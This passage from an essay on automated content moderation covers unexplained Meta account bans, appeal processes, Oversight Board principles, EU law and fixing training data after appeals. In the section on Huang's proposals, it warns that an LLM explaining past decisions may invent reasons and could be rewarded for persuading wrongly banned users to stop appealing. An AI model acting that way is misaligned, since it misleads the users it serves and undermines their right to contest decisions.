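| Accusation | We understood "them" to mean the children in the video, and the caption as a threat to kill them. |
| Rule | Violent threats. The rule allows exaggerated language about sport, but we decided that this exception did not apply because we took the children to be the target. |
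| How we decided | Users reported the video. An AI model judged that it broke the rule, and two reviewers agreed. |
| Penalty | A permanent ban from 14 May. We will not delete your data while you can still appeal. |
| Your reply | You have six months to explain in your own words and attach files. You don't need to log in. Someone who took no part in the first decision will read your reply. |

The coach can now see the error and reply that "them" means Saturday's opponents. The coach can also attach the fixture list, which neither the model nor the reviewers had.

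Software should copy the caption from the saved original, because the model's rationale may misquote it. For a ban, a person should approve the wording of the accusation. Staff will then have checked the stated justification, but it may not be why the model flagged the post.

The time and device matter because the account's owner may not have posted the item. *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism*, from Denver7, describes how Lauren Anderson woke in Denver to an email from Meta about a login to her Facebook account from New York. Within hours Meta had permanently disabled the account, telling her only that she had violated "community standards". Her husband later found unfamiliar logins in her account data and signs that someone had uploaded illegal images during an identity check. If her version of events is right, Meta punished the wrong person. A notice with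 the time and place of the upload would have let her contest the ban on that ground.

A platform cannot send a user a copy of an image of child abuse, but it can tell them when the image was uploaded, which device sent it and which part of the service received it. It can also include a short, neutral description that a person has checked against the image.

Detailed notices carry risks, but none that justifies withholding the item and the accusation from everyone. Someone who trades such images could use the notices to work out which files the software recognises, and a notice could warn a suspect during a police investigation. The platform can reduce the first risk by leaving out how it detected the file, and it can delay the notice if the police ask. It should also avoid revealing who reported a post. If only one person received a threatening message, even "a user reported this" identifies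 her.

### Meta's mistaken bans

In 2025 and 2026 many people said that Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation without telling them what they had posted. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays an Australian ABC News report about Madison Archer, a beautician. In June 2025, after a video in which she appeared with her daughter, Meta permanently disabled the Instagram account she used for her business. She appealed minutes later, and Meta rejected the appeal. After ABC News contacted the company, Meta restored the account and told her, "We're sorry that we've got this wrong".

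Several American cases followed the same pattern. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* reports that Monica Montone, who owns a gym in Pennsylvania, faced the same accusation. Dozens of people contacted CBS's Philadelphia station after it helped a local business owner regain her accounts. One of them, George Dixon, feared a visit from the police or the FBI. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, said Meta never explained what had triggered his ban and rejected his appeal within minutes.

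One case closely resembles the coach's. Rachel Froio, who owns a restaurant in Massachusetts, told Boston 25 News that she had shared a video of her staff with the words "love these kids". Meta then shut down her Instagram account over alleged child sexual exploitation. She believes the video was the reason, but Meta has not confirmed it. Unlike Archer, she recovered her accounts within a few days by following Meta's automated prompts.

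Other users never learned even the general accusation. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost accounts holding 20 years of photographs and contacts in September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes without telling her which rule she had broken, according to TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’*. SmarterArticles, citing CBC News, adds that she paid US$14.99 for a subscription, hoping to reach a person. A chatbot closed her request because she had "reached her limit of support interactions".

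These reports cannot show how common such bans are, because they rely mostly on users' own accounts and reporters tend to choose cases in which the ban looks unjust. More than 66,000 people have signed a petition for human review, but a signature is not evidence of a wrongful ban. The evidence in Archer's case is stronger because Meta admitted the mistake.

The cause is even less certain. Users who spoke to CBS News blamed AI moderation, but none of these reports identifies what caused a particular ban. It could have been image matching, a classifier, an LLM or a person. In some cases, the cause was hacking. The Next Web reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees, but nothing worked until the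 New York Times intervened.

### Who decides the appeal

Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* goes further and says that expert teams make "the final decision" on these appeals.

That is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with refusals within minutes. A quick refusal does not prove that software acted alone, since the Snapchat moderators described earlier took about 18 seconds a post. "Final decision" may also refer only to a last stage that many appeals never reach. But Meta told Ault that she could not appeal again. If its statement covers her case, a member of an expert team rejected her appeal over the loss of a 20-year-old account within minutes, without asking her for an explanation. If not, users need to know which appeals the statement does cover.

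The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's older tools had banned all five and that the newer ones make fewer mistakes, according to The Next Web. If so, those bans are not evidence against Meta's new AI systems, but his answer leaves open who refused the appeals. The newspaper also interviewed Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal. Meta cited its rules on fraud and deception but never identified the post at issue, according to Notebookcheck. It rejected her appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. A newer tool doesn't help a user whom an older one wrongly banned if the appeal fails to correct the mistake.

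Froio's quick recovery suggests that the harm comes from automated refusals more than from automation in general. A platform could let software restore an account when the evidence clearly favours the user, but require a person to review every case before refusing an appeal. This would save staff time without letting software reject a blameless user's appeal. The main danger is that hackers and real offenders would learn how to get the software to restore accounts, so when the accusation is serious, a person would still need to review the case before either restoring the account or refusing the appeal.

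### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban because the pictures were credible threats to shoot her. It also agreed with removing three other posts, which included a sexual insult against her and an anti-gay slur.

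The Board nevertheless had serious concerns about how Meta bans people. It had received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, many from users who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material, given them no explanation or refused their appeals within moments. The Board did not investigate these complaints, which it called anecdotal. Its rules at the time did not allow it to hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts.

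The Board criticized the lack of intermediate penalties on Instagram. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but stops them from broadcasting live and eventually disables them. It had blocked this account from broadcasting live ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The Board doubted that this would deter someone whose violations were ordinary posts, especially since only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. It suggested a period in which the user can read but not post.

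The Board also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other. According to one page, a user may be barred from creating content for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. For a single "egregious" violation, which can lead to an immediate ban, reviewers have only broad factors to consider, such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board warned that different reviewers could reach different results on the same facts.

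Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. Several match the notice described above. A platform should name the rule and the penalty, explain the role of automation, disclose any government request, and give users a downloadable record of their violations and appeals. People who have lost their accounts should still have access to this information. The Board also wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire". It considers an appeal ineffective if the same automated process runs again on the same inputs, and it wants human review to take priority in edge cases.

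The coach's case shows why new inputs matter. If the platform gives the same caption to the same model, the model will probably misread "them" again. Even an automated second review has a better chance of reading the caption correctly if it includes the coach's reply and the fixture list.

The Board's principles do not explicitly require a platform to identify the post or quote the words at issue. A platform could tell the coach the rule, the penalty and the role of automation without telling him which of his posts it meant.

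Meta also failed the journalist. It did not promptly review either threat, and it banned the account only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board pointed out that someone without her connections would have had no recourse. Archer and Rodney similarly had to rely on news organisations.

In its first response, Meta welcomed the decision and promised to publish initial responses after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reported in July that Meta had said it would respond in two months.

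Denver7 later reported that Meta had marked several of the Board's recommendations as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility". These probably come from earlier cases, since the June decision contained no formal recommendations, so they are weak evidence of how Meta responded to the new principles. In one that is still relevant here, the Board had asked for a different person to review each appeal, and Meta replied that extending this to more kinds of review could create an "increased operational burden".

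On 2 December the Oversight Board announced another account case, which it has not yet decided. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) explains that Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account in February 2026. Its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer found the violation after two users reported the account. Because the account had no other content, a notice for such a ban would need to identify the picture and the name.

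Meta referred both cases to the Board, and neither resembles the complaints in the public comments. The first account holder had made serious threats, and the second did not appeal. A ruling on someone like Archer would better test Meta's notices and appeals, because the central question would be whether the accusation was true.

### What European law requires

Users in the European Union have more rights than Ault in Canada or Anderson in the United States. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a platform removes or demotes content, or suspends or closes an account, for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The statement must include:

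- the restriction, and where relevant its duration and the countries it covers
- the facts and circumstances on which the platform relied
- any use of automated means, both in detecting the content and in making the decision
- the law or rule, and why the platform considers the content to have broken it
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The information a platform gives the user must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. "Your account doesn't follow our safety rules" clearly fails this standard because it contains no facts. The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. The platform must identify the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary.

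A false statement of reasons can look complete. For example, "You threatened to kill the children in your video of 12 May" contains a fact, a date and an accusation. Article 17 helps the coach because the statement lets him see that the accusation is wrong. The platform still has to check the accusation before sending it.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle complaints diligently and reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user did not break the rules. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Software may still prepare a case or suggest an answer. A reviewer who approves every suggestion within seconds might comply with the article's wording but defeat its purpose. The requirement also applies to successful complaints,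 so a platform that uses software to restore accounts in the EU still needs staff to supervise it. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, but not from Article 17.

In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence with their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, the coach could have appealed but could not have explained whom he meant by "them".

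Users may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A platform that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

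Losing an account is more likely to count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR if the user earns a living through it than if she rarely uses it. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a case in which X had reduced the visibility of a user's account without telling him. The court found X's explanation too vague for Article 17 of the DSA and treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22.

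A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human gives it a token check. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a moderation model whose verdicts reviewers almost always approve.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with rules on when such decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A platform could then more easily argue that its contract with users permits automated bans. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention. It will take effect only if the European Parliament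 and the member states adopt it.

### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 of the DSA lets a user take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform bears the costs if it loses. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding solution. Hanson could use this route from Portugal even though Meta had told her no further review was possible.

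These bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved, but the users who reach them are far from typical. They must know that the bodies exist and have the patience to use them, and they usually believe they can win. Someone who posted a real threat has little reason to appeal. A platform may also concede a case before the body rules, which would remove some of the platform's weakest cases from the total.

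A decision can be overturned without anyone examining the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, can decide in the user's favour by default if a platform doesn't supply that content. To judge how well a platform's own appeals work, readers would need separate figures for default decisions, for content and accounts, and for disputes that had already gone through an internal appeal. A high reversal rate in the last group would be good evidence that the platform's reviewers were repeating the original mistakes.

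### Accuracy and legitimacy

Some people disagree that the main purpose of notice, reasons and appeal should be to correct errors. In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that researchers focus too much on accuracy and too little on legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a platform's power over what they may say.

He argues that calling a decision accurate requires a correct answer to compare it with, and that in some cases reasonable people will never agree on one. Even expert judges often differ. Of the 43 free-speech cases the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024, 26 had dissenting opinions. A global platform that insisted on one correct answer to every dispute would impose one set of values on users from many cultures.

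Huang separates easy cases from hard ones. An easy case has a clear answer, and users can expect a platform to decide it correctly, quickly and openly. A case is hard if its facts are complex, if the rule is vague, if several rules conflict, or if applying the rule literally would defeat its purpose. In hard cases the platform earns acceptance by giving good reasons and letting the user take part.

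He illustrates the conflict between rules with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack during the Vietnam War. Facebook removed it under its ban on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance. People could agree on what the picture showed and still disagree about whether it should stay up. An error rate helps little in such a dispute, but a published explanation lets people challenge the platform's priorities.

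The obvious reply is that good procedure does not undo the injustice of a false accusation. If Meta had sent Archer a courteous, well-reasoned letter and given her a hearing, but still concluded that her family video exploited a child, she would have suffered the same injustice. A fair process might make it worse by convincing other people that the accusation was true.

Huang can accept much of this. He demands accuracy in easy cases, and he lists child sexual abuse material among the content that generally needs less context. By his own standard, a false accusation involving such material is a serious failure. He also stresses that even a 0.01% error rate would be worrying if most of the errors fell on one minority.

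His first kind of hard case confuses whether a moderator can tell what a speaker meant with whether the speaker meant anything definite. He gives the example "William is such a Cheesehead", which may be an affectionate name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers or an old insult against the Dutch. A moderator may lack the context to tell, but the speaker did mean something by it. Similarly, whom the coach meant by "them" in his caption is a question of fact, however hard it is for a stranger to answer, and the platform can be wrong about it. The difficulty of such cases is a reason to gather more evidence or to abstain, but it does not make accuracy less important.

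Procedure is valuable in these cases mainly because it helps the platform find the truth. The notice lets the coach see the mistake, and his reply supplies the missing fact. In a dispute like the one over the photograph, where the facts are settled, giving people reasons and letting them participate are valuable in themselves. A platform therefore needs to establish what a post says and shows before it asks whether people could reasonably disagree about the rule.

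Huang's proposals for LLMs make this order especially important. He suggests that they sort easy cases from hard ones, give human reviewers background information, and discuss decisions with users. These uses could help if the model passes on what the user writes instead of merely defending the ban. He also wants LLMs to explain decisions made by people or older tools. Because the model would have to justify a decision already made, it may invent a reason. Huang acknowledges the risk of hallucination but says imperfect explanations can still be convincing and leave users generally satisfied. When the accusation is false, a convincing explanation could persuade a blameless person to stop appealing, and a platform that judged its notices by user satisfaction could reward the model for doing so.

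### After a successful appeal

An upheld appeal should help more people than the one who made it. When a reviewer restores the coach's account, she should record that the model misidentified the target of a sporting boast, because "Appeal upheld" alone doesn't give anyone else enough information to act on.

Staff can then search for other penalties with the same features. They might look for decisions by the same model version, under the same rule, in which the caption mentions a match and the rationale describes a threat. An embedding search can find similar posts that use different words, such as "destroy them" instead of "kill them".

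Suppose the search finds 600 removals in three months. Staff examine a random 60 and judge 42 of them wrong, or 70%. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so roughly 350 to 490 of the 600 removals were mistakes. The platform should not restore all 600 posts automatically, because some may be real threats. At 18 seconds a post, one person could review the other 540 in under three hours, though difficult cases would take longer. The platform should correct every mistake it finds, whether or not the user appealed, and tell those users what it got wrong.

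It should also record that a person has cleared the coach's video, so that the same flag cannot get him banned again the next day. The Next Web describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again within days over copyright, and then restored once more. The second ban had a different stated reason, so a record of the first mistake might not have prevented it. Temporarily requiring human review before any further ban on a restored account would be more likely to work.

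The training data needs correcting too. Meta trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Such records are useful if the reviewers examined the cases properly. If a reviewer, or another model, wrongly refuses the coach's appeal, his caption will be labelled "threat, confirmed on appeal", and the next model will learn the mistake from what looks like especially reliable evidence. Engineers should therefore leave out appeals that only software decided and should not count a decision as correct merely because nobody challenged it.

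An overturned decision isn't always a reliable label, since reviewers sometimes restore posts that break the rules. An independent labeller should judge the verdict and the rationale separately before the training data is changed. For the coach's post, the corrected record would read "no violation" and note that "them" refers to the opposing team. If the correct reading depends on the fixture list, the record should include the list or mark the post as ambiguous. Otherwise the model may learn to supply an opponent the post doesn't mention.

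Some corrected cases should stay out of training and go into a permanent test set, which engineers run before releasing each new version of the model. A version trained on the coach's caption could pass by memorizing it. The test should therefore include similar boasts in other sports and languages, along with real threats against players, to check that the model has not learned to ignore the word "kill" whenever a post mentions a match.
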